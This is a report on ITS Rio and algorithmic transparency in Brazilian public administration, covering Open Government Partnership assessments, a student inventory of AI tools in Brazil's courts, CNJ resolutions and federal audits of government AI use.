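# ITS Rio on algorithmic transparency and the use of AI in Brazilian public administration

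## ITS Rio, Fabro Steibel and the state's use of AI in Brazil

The Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio) is a Brazilian non-profit research institute. It says it analyses the legal, social, economic and cultural sides of technology and argues for policies that protect privacy, free expression and access to knowledge. Part of its work concerns algorithmic transparency, which means telling a stated audience which automated systems an organisation uses, why it uses them, what data they use and how they reach their outputs. This matters in Brazil because public bodies already use software to assess social security claims and to help run the courts.

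ITS Rio can study, advise and persuade, but it has no authority over any of these bodies. Formal powers lie with the Federal Court of Accounts (TCU), which audits the federal administration from outside the executive; the Office of the Comptroller General (CGU), the executive's own control and transparency body; and the National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the administration of the courts.

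### The institute and its money

Ronaldo Lemos, Sérgio Branco and Carlos Affonso Souza founded ITS Rio in 2013. The founders had by then worked in the field for about ten years, starting with copyright and Creative Commons licences, according to Lemos and Souza in ITS Rio's *Relatório Anual 2016* (2017). They also belonged to the group that conceived the Marco Civil da Internet, the 2014 law on the rights of internet users in Brazil.

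The early projects had more to do with participation than with AI. In 2015 the institute launched Mudamos, a website where citizens debated political reform and then public security. Staff turned the comments into recommendations for officials. About 2,500 people registered in the first year. A project for the state government of Rio Grande do Sul was closer to the later work. The state wanted a single account, Login Cidadão, for all its digital services. ITS Rio, the World Bank and the American consultancy Robinson + Yu wrote the terms of use and the privacy policy. They had to deal with the problem that an account able to link government databases, though convenient for citizens, also makes their data easier for officials to access.

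ITS Rio turned to algorithms in 2016 and 2017. Lemos named data science and machine learning among the institute's critical fields for 2016. The philanthropic organisation Luminate then committed $575,000 over 24 months for work on blockchain, algorithmic accountability and open data, according to its *Instituto de Tecnologia e Sociedade do Rio de Janeiro (ITS) 2017 Grant*, though its profile of the institute, *ITS Rio*, dates the start of this support to 2016. Luminate committed a further $900,000 over 36 months in 2019, partly for algorithmic accountability, and added $80,000 for a short project in 2021. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Instituto de Tecnologia e Sociedade do Rio de Janeiro 2023* records a grant of $167,900 from September 2023 to June 2025 for a debate on the wider theme of "technodiversity", the idea that rules on AI and privacy should take account of local values and cultures.

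ITS Rio has published its funding rules and the names of funders and partners, but few amounts. *ITS's Guidelines and Independence* (2017) bars any funder from supplying more than 20% of the overall budget and supporters from interfering in projects or results. It also states that board members receive no pay and that an international firm audits the accounts every year. Courses bring in a growing share of income. The 2016 annual report has a single list of "funders and partners" that includes Google Brasil, Facebook, the online marketplace Mercado Livre, the Ford Foundation, the Open Society Foundations and the World Bank. The list gives no sums and does not separate funders from partners, so readers cannot tell which of the technology companies paid the institute, or how much. This matters because ITS Rio comments on how the state should regulate and buy technology.

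Spread evenly, Luminate's two large grants come to between $287,500 and $300,000 a year, so the institute would meet the 20% rule only if its annual budget was at least roughly $1.4 to $1.5 million. The guidelines don't give a budget figure.

### Fabro Steibel's posts

Fabro Steibel, the institute's executive director, has a doctorate in communications from the University of Leeds. He has also been independent researcher for Brazil at the Open Government Partnership (OGP), an international body that dates from 2011 and whose member governments publish action plans on transparency, participation and accountability. There he assessed whether Brazil kept its promises. He has also been an open government fellow of the Organization of American States (OAS), the regional body of the states of the Americas. The OGP's *Fabro Steibel* lists all three posts without dates.

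The Org's *Fabro Steibel*, a profile on a website that aggregates careers, gives start dates of October 2013 for ITS Rio, 2014 for the OGP and March 2015 for the OAS. An aggregator is weak evidence, but the dates are consistent with the other sources. The institute's annual report lists Steibel on the team in 2014–15, and CopyrightX's *Fabro Steibel*, a biography last updated in February 2018, lists him in all three posts. It is less clear when the OGP and OAS posts ended. The e-Governance Conference's *Fabro Steibel*, from 2024, omits both and adds a seat on the National Data Protection Council, which advises Brazil's data protection authority. The World Economic Forum's undated profile, *Fabro Steibel*, still lists both in the present tense.

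For some years, though, the same person assessed the Brazilian government's openness for the OGP and directed an institute that was trying to influence Brazilian policy.

### One benefit claim and four kinds of disclosure

"Transparency" covers several practices that have little in common. It helps to ask of each what the public body discloses, to whom, when, and what the recipient can do with the information.

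| Practice | What the body discloses | To whom | When | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing source code | The text of the program | Anyone | At launch and with each new version | Check written rules and look for faults |
| Describing a system | Its purpose, data, supplier and error rates, and the part officials play | The public | Before use, with updates | Question the use and find out who answers for it |
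| Explaining one decision | The facts and criteria that counted in that case | The person affected | With the decision or on request | Correct a mistake, appeal |
| Allowing an audit | The system, its data and its logs | An auditor, often in confidence | At intervals or after complaints | Measure errors across all cases and press for changes |

In a hypothetical case, a woman applies for a sickness benefit. Software compares her claim with employment and medical records and gives it a risk score of 0.82. All claims that score above 0.70 go into a separate queue, where an official refuses hers.

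If the agency publishes the source code, a programmer can read the threshold of 0.70 and the list of records the software consults. If officials wrote all the rules by hand, that may be most of what there is to know. But if the score comes from machine learning, the code shows how the system was trained, not how much weight each fact has in the score. Those weights come from thousands of past claims, which the agency cannot publish because they are other people's personal data. Publishing the code can also help a fraudster stay below the threshold. The woman gains nothing directly unless she can program.

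A plain-language description of the system is more useful to her. She can learn from it that the agency scores claims, which databases it uses, which company supplied the software and which office is responsible. A journalist or a member of Congress can use the same description to ask why the agency needs the system at all. But the description is the same for every claimant, so it doesn't include her score of 0.82.

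For that, she needs an explanation of her own case, for instance that the software found no social security contributions after March because her employer had registered her under an old number. She can then send in her payslips and appeal. She still cannot know how many other people the same fault has affected.

An auditor with access to the logs can count how many claims above 0.70 turned out to be valid and compare refusals between regions or groups. The comparison matters because a model can disadvantage a group without using any data that names it. ITS Rio's *Transparência e Governança nos algoritmos* (2017), a study of private credit bureaus, gives the postcode as an example. A postcode is harmless by itself, but when combined with social and demographic data it can stand in for the kind of people who live there. The audit helps the woman only if the agency then reopens old refusals.

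The federal government recommends a different measure, on-screen labels showing that AI is at work, in gov.br's *Guia de Design de Transparência* (2026), a design guide for digital public services. The guide explicitly leaves algorithmic transparency and technical audits to other instruments. It rightly argues that a person who does not know that software took part in a decision cannot ask for an explanation or a human review. But an agency could follow all its advice on labels and the woman would still have no explanation of how she came to score 0.82.

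The four practices also do not oblige anyone to correct mistakes. That obligation comes from accountability, which requires a named body to justify a system's results and correct them, or face consequences. Cavalcante (2024), in *Inteligência Artificial e Responsabilidade Algorítmica*, applies the idea to everyone who creates, buys or uses an algorithm, so that an agency cannot pass the blame to its supplier.

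Cavalcante also describes a real counterpart to the invented claim. The National Social Security Institute (INSS) uses automated systems for the first assessment of benefit claims. A TCU audit found that refusals had risen markedly and that claimants did not get adequate explanations. The INSS had not replaced the staff it needed to analyse claims, and some cases took four times as long as the law allows. People with valid claims had to appeal. Cavalcante describes this as algorithmic bias combined with digital exclusion. The findings he cites are serious, but they do not establish bias, which would require comparing refusals between groups of claimants. They show that an outside auditor could see a pattern that no single claimant could have seen from a refusal letter.

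### From public records to ranking models

Brazil's access to information law, Law 12.527 of 2011, makes disclosure the rule and secrecy the exception. Public bodies must publish information of public interest without waiting for a request. For up to 100 years, only authorised officials and the person concerned may see personal information about that person's intimacy, private life, honour or image, unless another law or the person's consent allows wider access.

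The law works best when a document already contains the answer. In a dispute over the city of São Paulo's website, for example, the Supreme Federal Court held that a public body may publish the names and pay of its employees. ITS Rio's researchers relied on the same kind of openness for the credit bureau study, reading contracts that the law required public bodies to put online. A contract can show what an agency bought and on what terms, but not why the software gave one claimant 0.82 and her neighbour 0.31. Unless somebody designed the system to log its steps and produce reasons, there may be no document for a citizen to request.

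This is why people who had worked on open government moved on to algorithms. Access to records gives the public what the state has already written down, but with a ranking model, the state must first be required to write something down. The privacy exception is another obstacle, because the woman in the example can ask for her own file, but a researcher who wants to compare it with a thousand others generally cannot get the others.

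ITS Rio also saw a weakness in the privacy exception, which depends on linking a piece of data to a particular harm, such as damage to someone's honour. With automated processing, nobody can reliably predict the effect of a given piece of data, because the software may combine it with other data and draw conclusions about quite different parts of a person's life. The study therefore argued that people need concrete rights over the use of their data, whether or not they can point to a harm. At the time, Brazil had no general data protection law, while about 110 other countries did.

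The general data protection law (LGPD) of 2018 filled that gap. It regulates how public bodies, as well as companies, may collect and use personal data. Its Article 20 gives people the right to request a review of decisions based solely on automated processing. Schlottfeldt's *Revisão de decisão tomada com base em tratamento automatizado* compares this article with the corresponding European provision. The article may not cover the woman in the example, because an official signed her refusal. The federal design guide also treats a decision as automated when the software's result was the main element and the official merely approved it, but the guide cannot extend the right granted by the law.

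### ITS Rio's works on the subject

Only some of the institute's publications deal with the state's own systems. Several of the titles below come from ITS Rio's *Reports* catalogue, which gives no date for most entries.

- **2014–15:** terms of use and privacy policy for Login Cidadão, with the World Bank and Robinson + Yu. Concerns the state directly.
- **2017:** *Transparência e Governança nos algoritmos*, the credit bureau study. Concerns private firms.
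- **2020:** *The Future of AI in The Brazilian Judicial System*. Concerns the state directly, through the courts.
- **Undated, probably 2018 to 2020 from its place in the catalogue:** *LGPD and The Public Sector*. Concerns the state directly, though its subject is data protection in general.
- **Undated:** *National strategies for artificial intelligence*, *AI20* and *Regulatory Ecosystem in the European Union*. These concern AI policy and regulation in general.
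- **Undated, among the newest titles in 2026:** *An AI Safety and Opportunities Institute for Brazil*. Concerns AI governance in general.

The institute's work on GovTech (technology made for or with government, and the policy of acquiring it) also concerns the state directly. Its most recent output focuses less on the state. In 2026, the top reports on ITS Rio's front page cover competition, the proposed AI safety institute and climate action. A recent article uses the dispute between the picture agency Getty Images and the AI company Stability to introduce Bill 2338/2023, the proposed general law on AI in Brazil.

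## Checking whether a government keeps its openness promises

Brazil was one of the eight governments that founded the Open Government Partnership (OGP), and it has since written six OGP action plans. The OGP's Independent Reporting Mechanism (IRM) checks these plans against fixed criteria. Anyone can apply the same criteria to promises about algorithms, although Brazil's plans have so far contained few such promises.

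### How the cycle works

Officials and civil society organisations first draft a plan of commitments, each with responsible bodies, milestones and dates. In Brazil the CGU coordinates the work and an interministerial committee approves the plan. A working group of civil society organisations advises the committee but has no vote on it. Public bodies then normally have about two years to carry out the commitments, though the current plan runs for four. Finally, the IRM compares the results with what the government promised.

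Steibel wrote two reports on each plan he assessed, one after the first year and one at the end. Much of the work was checking evidence, as his *Brazil End-of-Term Report 2016–2018* (2020) shows. The government told him that it had put best practices for online participation on a portal. He searched the portal, found none and recorded the milestone as not achieved. Officials also dropped three of the seven milestones in a commitment on local government without notifying the OGP, so he judged the commitment on its original text. He still rated it as substantially completed, even though a good deal of the work was unfinished.

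### Steibel's two plans

Coelho and Waisbich assessed the first plan in *Relatório de Progresso 2011–2013* (2019). Steibel assessed the second (2013–2016) and third (2016–2018), and Soares de Freitas and Espillat assessed the fourth in *Brazil Transitional Results Report 2018–2021*. The figures for the second and third plans come from the 2020 report and Steibel's *Brasil Relatório Final do Período 2013-2016* (2017). The figures for the fifth plan come from the Open Government Partnership's *Results Report* (2024).

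| Plan | Assessed by | Commitments | Completed | Substantially completed | Major or outstanding change in openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–2013 | Coelho and Waisbich | 32 | 25 (78%) | No separate count | Not measured |
| 2013–2016 | Steibel | 52 | 34 (65%) | 10 (19%) | 9 (17%) |
| 2016–2018 | Steibel | 16 | 3 (19%) | 7 (44%) | 3 (19%) |
| 2018–2021 | Soares de Freitas and Espillat | 11 | 6 (55%) | 2 (18%) | 3 (27%) |
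| 2021–2023 | IRM | 12 | 2 (17%) | 6 (50%) | New scale: 9 moderate, none significant |

The report on the fifth plan gives the number of complete or substantially complete commitments as nine in a summary box but eight in the text.

A completion rate is weak evidence of openness. In the second plan, the government completed or substantially completed 85% of its commitments, but Steibel found a major or outstanding change in practice in only 17%. The main gains were in land records, online participation, corporate transparency and consumer data. Several commitments in the first plan were promises to organise a conference or seminar, which a government can complete just by holding the event.

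The OGP has partly conceded this point. The IRM added the question "Did it open government?" to its end-of-term reports to look beyond deliverables to changes in practice. In early 2015 it also limited its star for exemplary commitments to potentially "transformative" ones. Moderate potential had previously been enough. Brazil lost 12 stars because of the change and kept one, as Steibel noted in *Brasil* (2017), the report on the second plan's first year.

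### One court commitment, criterion by criterion

In the third plan, the Superior Electoral Court promised to introduce electronic case files in the regional electoral courts by 2017. This is a useful example because the court presented a new computer system as a transparency measure. Steibel's *Brazil Progress Report 2016–17* (2018) rates the promise on three criteria about its wording, and then on progress so far.

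*Specificity* is rated none, low, medium or high, depending on whether an outsider could verify the activities and measure the results. Steibel chose medium because the court had set a goal and a deadline but had not described the training or the infrastructure.

To assess *relevance*, the researcher asks whether the government will disclose more information, give the public more influence over decisions or make officials more answerable. Technology counts only if it serves one of these aims. Steibel accepted that electronic files would improve access to information. That was a fairly generous judgment, since the court's main problem was slow and bureaucratic handling of cases.

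*Potential impact* is the difference between the situation at the start and the one that would exist if the government did everything it promised. Steibel rated it minor here because the court had begun switching to electronic files in 2012 and the commitment left out the most local electoral courts, where most cases start.

The final rating for *completion* was substantial. The court had finished four of the five milestones, and the system was running in 22 states. Steibel found no evidence for the fifth, which was to identify data that could help prevent problems during the rollout.

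Steibel rated the last criterion, *change in practice*, as marginal on a scale of worsened, did not change, marginal, major and outstanding. Few people were using the system, which had 572 cases in Paraná and none in Espírito Santo. The free-expression organisation Article 19 had also objected that a person could previously read a file at the registry, but many courts now let only the parties open the electronic version. In some cases full access required a digital certificate that fewer than 2.5% of Brazilians had, a figure Steibel took from a newspaper column by Ronaldo Lemos, his colleague at ITS Rio.

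On this evidence, "did not change" would have been at least as easy to defend, and perhaps "worsened" for some courts. Steibel's explanation relies heavily on what searchable files could make possible later. He had recommended that the next plan repeat the commitment and add published datasets of electoral cases. The government did not adopt the recommendation, and the fourth plan contained no commitment directly about the judiciary.

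The ratings for potential impact also proved a poor guide to results. Steibel had rated two of the third plan's 16 commitments as potentially transformative. One, on digital educational resources, did very well. The government bought openly licensed materials for more than 100,000 schools and opened a platform with 28,000 items. The other, on data from prison inspections, stalled. The government's call for partners to work on prison transparency drew no applicants, according to the Open Government Partnership's *Brazil's Open Government Journey*, an account of the country's record up to November 2024. A commitment on public participation in federal planning, which Steibel had rated as minor, ended with an "outstanding" change in practice. Sixteen commitments are too few for a statistical conclusion, but these results are a reason not to rely on a rating of the wording alone.

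### Who chooses the promises

A government can score well by promising only what it finds easy. Civil society organisations took part in consultations on the second plan, but they disagreed with the final list of commitments and saw the government's decision as unilateral. Many stopped following the plan. Steibel attributed this break with the government largely to excessive optimism on both sides and to officials' failure to explain how they would choose the final commitments.

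The CGU responded by setting up a formal civil society working group. For the third plan, the public ranked themes online, and officials and organisations wrote the commitments together. Steibel called this a major improvement in the process, but rated ten of the 16 commitments as having minor potential impact. He also recommended that the next plan deal with party financing and corruption, which the Car Wash investigation was then exposing.

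The same tension appears in the sixth plan, for 2023 to 2027. The working group had grown from three organisations to nine, and four of the eight topics came from civil society, according to the Open Government Partnership's *Action Plan Review* (2025). But no environmental topic got enough support in the consultation to enter the plan. The IRM now wants civil society to have votes on the interministerial committee, as it does on Mexico's equivalent body.

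### Staying in the OGP while openness declines

Membership in the Open Government Partnership does not prevent a government from becoming more secretive. Brazil's record on land is the clearest example. The only star in the country's second plan went to a system for publishing land records. The partnership acknowledges that restrictions President Jair Bolsonaro imposed by decree held back later commitments to open the land registries. Soares de Freitas and Espillat found that the fourth plan's land commitment was only partly implemented. The milestones that officials reported as complete were mostly meetings and lists of demands, and did little to improve the land system.

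An academic article, *The Open Government Partnership*, concludes that the governments of Brazil, the United States and the United Kingdom used the OGP as a "smoke screen" to distract from corruption and secrecy.

The OGP's defenders reply that the process preserved some cooperation when the government was closing other channels. Both officials and civil society representatives told the IRM that this was one of the fifth plan's main achievements. Under the plan, environmental agencies and civil society organisations also agreed on 33 actions to improve public databases, and work on human rights data prepared the way for an observatory that the next government launched in December 2023. The Global Democracy Coalition, also favourable to the OGP, adds that activists, academics and officials formed a group at a regional summit in 2022 and continued to meet in Brazil afterwards.

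These replies deserve some weight, but they come mostly from people who took part in the process or support it. Nobody can observe what the same agencies would have done without an OGP plan. The replies also don't refute the charge of a smoke screen, because a government can use a plan to improve its image while committed officials use it to get useful work done.

A stronger defence is that some results arrive after the assessor has finished. In the third plan, the government promised to protect the identity of people who request public information, because there was evidence that officials treated some requesters worse than others. The commitment ran into legal obstacles, and Steibel recorded limited completion and a marginal change. The CGU and civil society organisations later worked around these obstacles in Fala.BR, the federal platform for such requests, which records who is asking,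 as the law requires, but hides the name from the agency that answers. Researchers prepare the IRM's end-of-term reports only a few months after a plan ends, so the reports are bound to miss some such changes.

They will also miss later reversals. The Open Government Partnership reports that agencies now wrongly cite the data protection law (LGPD) to refuse requests or withdraw information they had already published. It also describes continuing problems with opaque budget amendments under Bolsonaro and his successor, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva.

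### Brazil's plans and AI

By November 2024, Brazil had made 130 commitments in six national plans by the OGP's count, though the totals in the individual reports add up to 131. The sixth plan runs until 2027. The OGP had also announced that Brazil would become the government co-chair of its steering committee in 2025.

None of the 108 commitments in the first, second, third and sixth plans is about AI, and AI is not among the main results that the IRM reports for the fourth and fifth. A milestone within a commitment on another subject may still involve an algorithm, and the government had a chance to add one when it revised the sixth plan at its mid-point. But these assessments contain no AI commitment whose results anyone could judge. The omission is notable because the government has promised open data in every plan.

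The IRM has changed its test since Steibel's reports. It now looks first for commitments that are verifiable, have an "open government lens" and show at least modest potential for results. It has also replaced "Did it open government?" with a rating of early results. The older test is more detailed, and it works well on two invented commitments:

- **Illustration A:** "The federal government will promote the transparent and ethical use of AI in public services."
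- **Illustration B:** "By 30 June 2028 the CGU will publish a register of every AI system that federal bodies use in decisions about individuals. Each entry will state the system's purpose, supplier, data sources, error rates and responsible office."

| Criterion | A: general promise | B: register |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | None. There is no activity to verify | High. An outsider can check the fields, the body and the date |
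| Relevance | Unclear. Nobody has to disclose anything | Clear for access to information, weaker for accountability, since the responsible office need not answer complaints |
| Potential impact | None or minor | Moderate, or more if the public has no comparable list |
| Completion | Officials could claim it after one seminar | An assessor can count entries and empty fields |
| Change in practice | Probably none | Depends on whether people can find and use the entries |

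Illustration B is a much better promise, but it could still disappoint. Suppose that on the due date the register lists 120 systems but gives error rates for only 30. An assessor might reasonably call that substantial completion, even though the most useful field is empty for the other 90.

The assessor would also need to know how many such systems federal bodies use in total. A list of 120 would cover 80% of them if the total were 150, but only 20% if it were 600. The count should come from a source other than the CGU, which would be reporting on its own promise.

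## Finding out which AI systems public bodies use

In early 2020 the National Council of Justice (CNJ) did not know which AI systems Brazil's courts were using. It oversaw 92 courts with a combined backlog of about 78 million cases. It let each court build its own tools, and many told neither the CNJ nor each other what they were building. The CNJ therefore asked for a way to map the tools and coordinate the work.

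### A student project for the CNJ

Six master's students at Columbia University in New York did the study in one semester. Their client was the CNJ, and their partner was ITS Rio, which gave them information and contacts and published the result. The students designed the inventory form, interviewed judges and wrote the recommendations. The web page for ITS Rio's *The Future of AI in The Brazilian Judicial System* credits "an international group of researchers" and calls the study the most comprehensive so far on AI in the Brazilian courts. The students themselves named time as a major constraint and warned of gaps.

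They found ten tools in eight courts by April 2020. Several of them sort or label documents. LEIA, in the state court of Acre, is meant to match lawsuits with precedents from higher courts. The Superior Court of Justice wanted its tool, Sócrates, to examine each appeal and recommend what to do with it. Poti, in Rio Grande do Norte, blocks and unblocks bank accounts. The list was almost certainly incomplete. Later in 2020, researchers at the Fundação Getulio Vargas published a count of 64 AI projects in 47 courts, cited in *Painel de Projetos com Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário* (Leitão, 2022), a master's dissertation at the national school for judges.

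The CNJ knew so little partly because the courts ran different software. The federal courts alone had at least eight systems for managing electronic case files. In 2013 the CNJ had ordered all courts to adopt a single system, the PJe, but several resisted. Sinapses, the CNJ's platform for building and sharing AI models, worked only with the PJe at the time, so a court on another system could build a tool that never appeared on the platform. A federal judge also told the students that intellectual property rights and bureaucracy discouraged courts from sharing. The students add that Brazilians avoid talking about their innovations for fear of making a mistake in public, but they give no evidence for this sweeping claim.

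The interviews are limited evidence. The students cancelled their research trip because of the pandemic, and they list only four judges, two from the Acre court and two federal judges of first instance. They also spoke to CNJ technical staff and data protection lawyers. These interviews can show what kinds of problems exist, but not how common they are. The study still states that a fifth of AI solutions face intellectual property problems, without explaining which solutions the students counted.

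### The 18 questions, applied to Victor

The students wanted technical staff in each court to fill in one form per tool. The table sorts the 18 questions into seven groups and applies them to Victor, the Supreme Federal Court's document classifier.

| Questions | What the court must state | Victor, from the study and its sources |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and stage (1–3, 5, 6) | Name, function, reason for using AI, case-file system, stage of development | Recognises patterns in legal texts, usually PDF files. The likely reason is workload, since the court receives about 42,000 cases every six months. Listed as in use in April 2020, but the same list includes tools still in testing. Case-file system not stated |
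| Origin and ownership (4, 12) | Who built the tool and who owns the code | Built with the University of Brasília. Owner not stated |
| Method (7–9) | Statistical technique, capabilities, use of unstructured data | Probably a neural network for text analysis. Handles unstructured data, much of it scanned paper |
| Data (10, 13–15) | Whether the team knows the training data, whether the tool uses personal data, who collected and shares the data | Probably case files, many of them from other courts. These normally name the parties, so they contain personal data. Sharing not stated |
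| Access to code (11) | Whether the public can review the code | Not stated |
| Ability to explain (16, 17) | Whether technical and non-technical staff can explain the inputs, the outputs and the process between them | Not stated |
| Reviews (18) | Quality checks, a search for bias in the training data, legal or administrative review | Not stated |

The entry on method is only probable because it is based on a 2018 paper, cited by the students, in which Silva and colleagues describe a neural network for classifying the Supreme Court's documents. Most of the blanks are in the rows that matter for accountability, and only the court or its university partner could fill them.

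The study is also inconsistent about Victor. It objects that nobody can know who develops the tool, yet names the University of Brasília as the court's partner. It first describes Victor as software that recognises patterns in text, but later as an example of tools that "recommend decisions", which is a very different function. The students tried out the form on Victor but did not publish the completed version, which might have settled the matter.

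### What a completed form would still leave out

The students adapted their 18 questions from the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a Canadian government questionnaire on automated decisions. They deliberately left out impact and asked only for descriptive information. This is defensible for a first census, since courts are more likely to return a short form. But the questions don't cover how often a tool is wrong, whether the people in a case know about it, or how they can challenge its output.

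The lack of a question about errors is odd, because the students recommend elsewhere that courts measure them. A hypothetical tool might search 1,000 appeals for the 50 that raise a particular issue. If it flags 40 appeals, 30 of them correctly, it has wrongly flagged 10 and missed 20.

- **Precision** is the share of flagged appeals that really raise the issue: 30 ÷ 40 = 75%.
- **Recall** is the share of relevant appeals that the tool finds: 30 ÷ 50 = 60%.
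- **The F1 score** combines the two: 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 ÷ (0.75 + 0.60), or about 0.67.
- **Accuracy** is the share of all appeals that the tool labels correctly: (30 + 940) ÷ 1,000 = 97%.

If a court reported only accuracy, this tool would look excellent, even though it missed 20 of the 50 appeals. A useful form would have separate fields for precision, recall and the cases on which the court measured them.

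The form also has smaller faults. Respondents state whether the team knows the training data, but not what the data are. The questions on personal data and on "personally identifiable information" largely overlap, and no question covers sealed cases. Technical staff have to judge what their non-technical colleagues can explain.

It is unclear how well the courts handled the form. One chapter reports that the students sent it to a sample of court technology chiefs, drawn from a list ITS Rio supplied, and then found it ready for wider use. But in the conclusion, the students write that they had tested it only internally. They don't say how many replies they received.

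ITS Rio and the CNJ were to make the form compulsory for anyone who developed or used AI in the courts. The answers would have given the two organisations "a full repository" of the tools, but the study doesn't provide for public access. ITS Rio, a private institute, would therefore have known more about the courts' software than the people whose cases went through it.

### Whether judges were really in control

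The students heard of no tool that decided cases by itself, and concluded that there was "no problem regarding human oversight" or trust in the tools' output. That does not follow, because a judge who signs a decision has the authority to reject a tool's suggestion but may lack the time or information to do so.

The study's figures suggest that judges had little time for each case. It counts 80 million cases in 2019 and 18,000 judges, or roughly 4,400 cases per judge. To clear that load in a year of 220 eight-hour days, a judge could spend about 24 minutes on each case.

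Tools that sort documents also act before the judge sees the file. If Victor attached an appeal to the wrong issue, the judge would see a plausible label and no sign that it needed checking. Poti is a harder case because wrongly freezing a bank account harms its owner immediately, even if the tool is only carrying out a judge's order.

Some judges also told the students that they could not fully rely on the tools, which still made mistakes. This is partly reassuring, since wary judges are more likely to check the results, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that trust was not a problem.

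A better test would compare how often judges change a tool's output with how often the output is wrong, but the form collects neither figure. Suppose an independent check finds errors in 10% of a tool's labels, and judges change 2% of the labels. The judges are then correcting at most a fifth of the errors.

### The CNJ's public list

The CNJ adopted Resolution 332, on ethics, transparency and governance in the courts' use of AI, on 21 August 2020, a few months after the students finished. Nothing shows that their study caused it. Leitão traces the resolution's inspiration to a European ethical charter on AI in judicial systems, which the resolution mentions. The resolution went further than the students' plan by requiring the CNJ to publish the courts' AI projects on its website.

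The CNJ's public panel listed 41 projects in 32 courts in December 2020. By May 2022 it listed 111 projects, 63 of them in use, in 53 courts and councils. Some of the increase may come from better reporting, because the Fundação Getulio Vargas had found 64 projects in 2020.

Leitão examined whether the 2022 panel gave the public adequate information, judging it on visibility (whether the information was complete and easy to find) and inferability (whether readers could draw sound conclusions from it). The panel failed on both. The data were incomplete and hard to find on the CNJ's website, and the CNJ had not properly defined the panel's audience. The last fault is probably the most basic, because an engineer who wants to reuse another court's code needs different information from a defendant who wants to know whether software handled her case.

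The National Council of Justice's *Resolution No. 615/2025* replaced Resolution 332 and, on paper, corrects several of these faults. Courts must register all their AI systems in Sinapses, low-risk systems before they are put into use and high-risk systems before development begins. The Council must publish a list of the systems with plain-language descriptions and risk levels, and revise it at least once a year. For high-risk systems, courts must also carry out an algorithmic impact assessment (a documented review of the harm a system could do and the measures against it) and publish the findings. This restores the part of the Canadian model that the students had dropped.

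Much therefore depends on a system's risk level. The court that develops or buys the system sets the level, although a national committee can change it. Classifying documents and finding relevant precedents are low-risk uses, while reaching conclusions about how the law applies to the facts of a case is high-risk. The CNJ has no authority over the Supreme Court, but the Court's Victor system illustrates the difference. As a document classifier, Victor would be low-risk and need no impact assessment. If it really recommended decisions, it could be high-risk.

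The resolution requires courts to publish accountability reports with evidence that they have disclosed each system's performance and risk of error, but the CNJ's list need not include error rates. Courts must also tell outside users, in simple language, about AI in the services they receive, but a judge who drafts a decision with generative AI may choose whether to mention it. The court's internal system must log the use either way, so an auditor can find out about it even when the losing party cannot. The resolution includes the possibility of contesting AI results as a principle but creates no separate procedure for doing so.

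Enforcement is fairly weak. The representatives of lawyers, prosecutors, public defenders and civil society on the national committee have no vote, much like the civil society group that advises on Brazil's OGP plans. The committee can set deadlines for corrections and report breaches to other authorities, but its monitoring is not disciplinary. Courts had until March 2026 to bring existing systems into line.

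### The federal executive

On 23 November 2026, Esther Dweck, the minister responsible for public management, announced that 78 federal executive bodies were running more than 300 AI systems and that about 600 more were in development. The government had counted 182 running systems in 2025. Queiroz (2026) reports in *Governo já opera mais de 300 sistemas de IA* that a national catalogue is still being built and that Dweck did not say how many systems had gone through a formal risk assessment.

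Unless the government names the systems, nobody outside it can verify the total or tell an office chatbot from software that scores benefit claims. A promise based on such a total would fail the OGP's test of specificity. The need for a list is also growing, because Dweck has announced two services that will let citizens change government records by chatting with software. She said the government's chat tools could work "without any error", but gave no accuracy figures.

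A survey by CGI.br, Brazil's internet steering committee, found AI in 59% of federal and state bodies, according to Jornal de Brasília's *IA já está em 59% dos órgãos públicos federais e estaduais* (2026). The survey measures how widely public bodies have adopted AI, but it cannot replace an inventory of their AI systems. Transparência Brasil, a non-governmental organisation, has mapped public bodies' AI tools. The government does not decide what an outside mapping includes, but researchers still depend heavily on what agencies publish or choose to answer.

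The Federal Court of Accounts (TCU) is in a stronger position because it can audit the agencies. It surveyed a range of bodies, including the post office, the agricultural research company Embrapa and Dataprev, which handles social security data. It found that the 2021 national AI strategy lacked formally established structures for carrying it out and monitoring it. The TCU then decided to check periodically how maturely federal bodies use AI and to establish its own method for auditing algorithms.

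Repeated checks make sense because any single survey soon goes out of date. In a follow-up to its survey, the TCU (2024) described the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, after the strategy was in place, as a landmark. In November 2026 the TCU convened the three branches of government to settle rules for AI in public service. Jornal de Brasília's *TCU reúne Três Poderes para fechar regras de uso da IA* (2026) reported that the meeting was expected to produce a national commitment on ethical limits and data protection.

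The CGU published its own audit that month. It found that rules on AI use were weak and varied between public bodies, and it called for mandatory ones (Nogueira, 2026, *CGU cobra regras obrigatórias e transparência para uso de inteligência artificial*). The government's digital secretariat replied that it was already preparing a unified policy. *Artificial intelligence in public management*, an article that the CGU's journal accepted in April 2026, also finds that Brazil has made progress in adopting AI but still has important gaps in its accountability mechanisms.

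On 2 December 2026 the CGU adopted binding rules that apply only to its own AI systems. According to Queiroz (2026), in *CGU institui política de IA e preserva propriedade das soluções tecnológicas*, officials must review AI results, more closely where the risk is higher, and must give their own reasons for decisions. The CGU must tell users about AI whenever this is possible and suits the context, and it has 180 days to adapt existing systems. The duty to give reasons is a better safeguard than the signature that satisfied the Columbia students, because an official who copies the software's result would break the rule.

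ITS Rio has also proposed an AI safety and opportunities institute for Brazil. It would help with these problems only if it had access to the systems that public bodies already run. The UK's AI Security Institute concentrates on the most capable commercial models, and a Brazilian institute could do the same work well without examining the software that scores benefit claims.

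## Buying AI for public services and explaining its decisions

ITS Rio has studied government technology with the Brava Foundation, a Brazilian philanthropic organisation. The project set out to map public initiatives in Brazil and abroad and to propose a direction for the country. Its web page, *GovTech*, gives no dates and names no reports. *GovTech* describes federal plans for digital transformation but also "a considerable gap between strategy and execution".

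The page gives no evidence for this diagnosis, though the TCU's later criticism of the 2021 AI strategy supports it. The TCU also found in 2022 that public bodies had few purchases of innovative technology under way or completed. To carry out a strategy, an agency must build, share or buy software, and that choice affects how much anyone can later find out about the software.

### Two civic tools

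ITS Rio has itself helped build public software. Neither of its two main tools makes decisions about citizens, so they offer limited lessons for buying AI, but they show what people can and cannot learn from open code.

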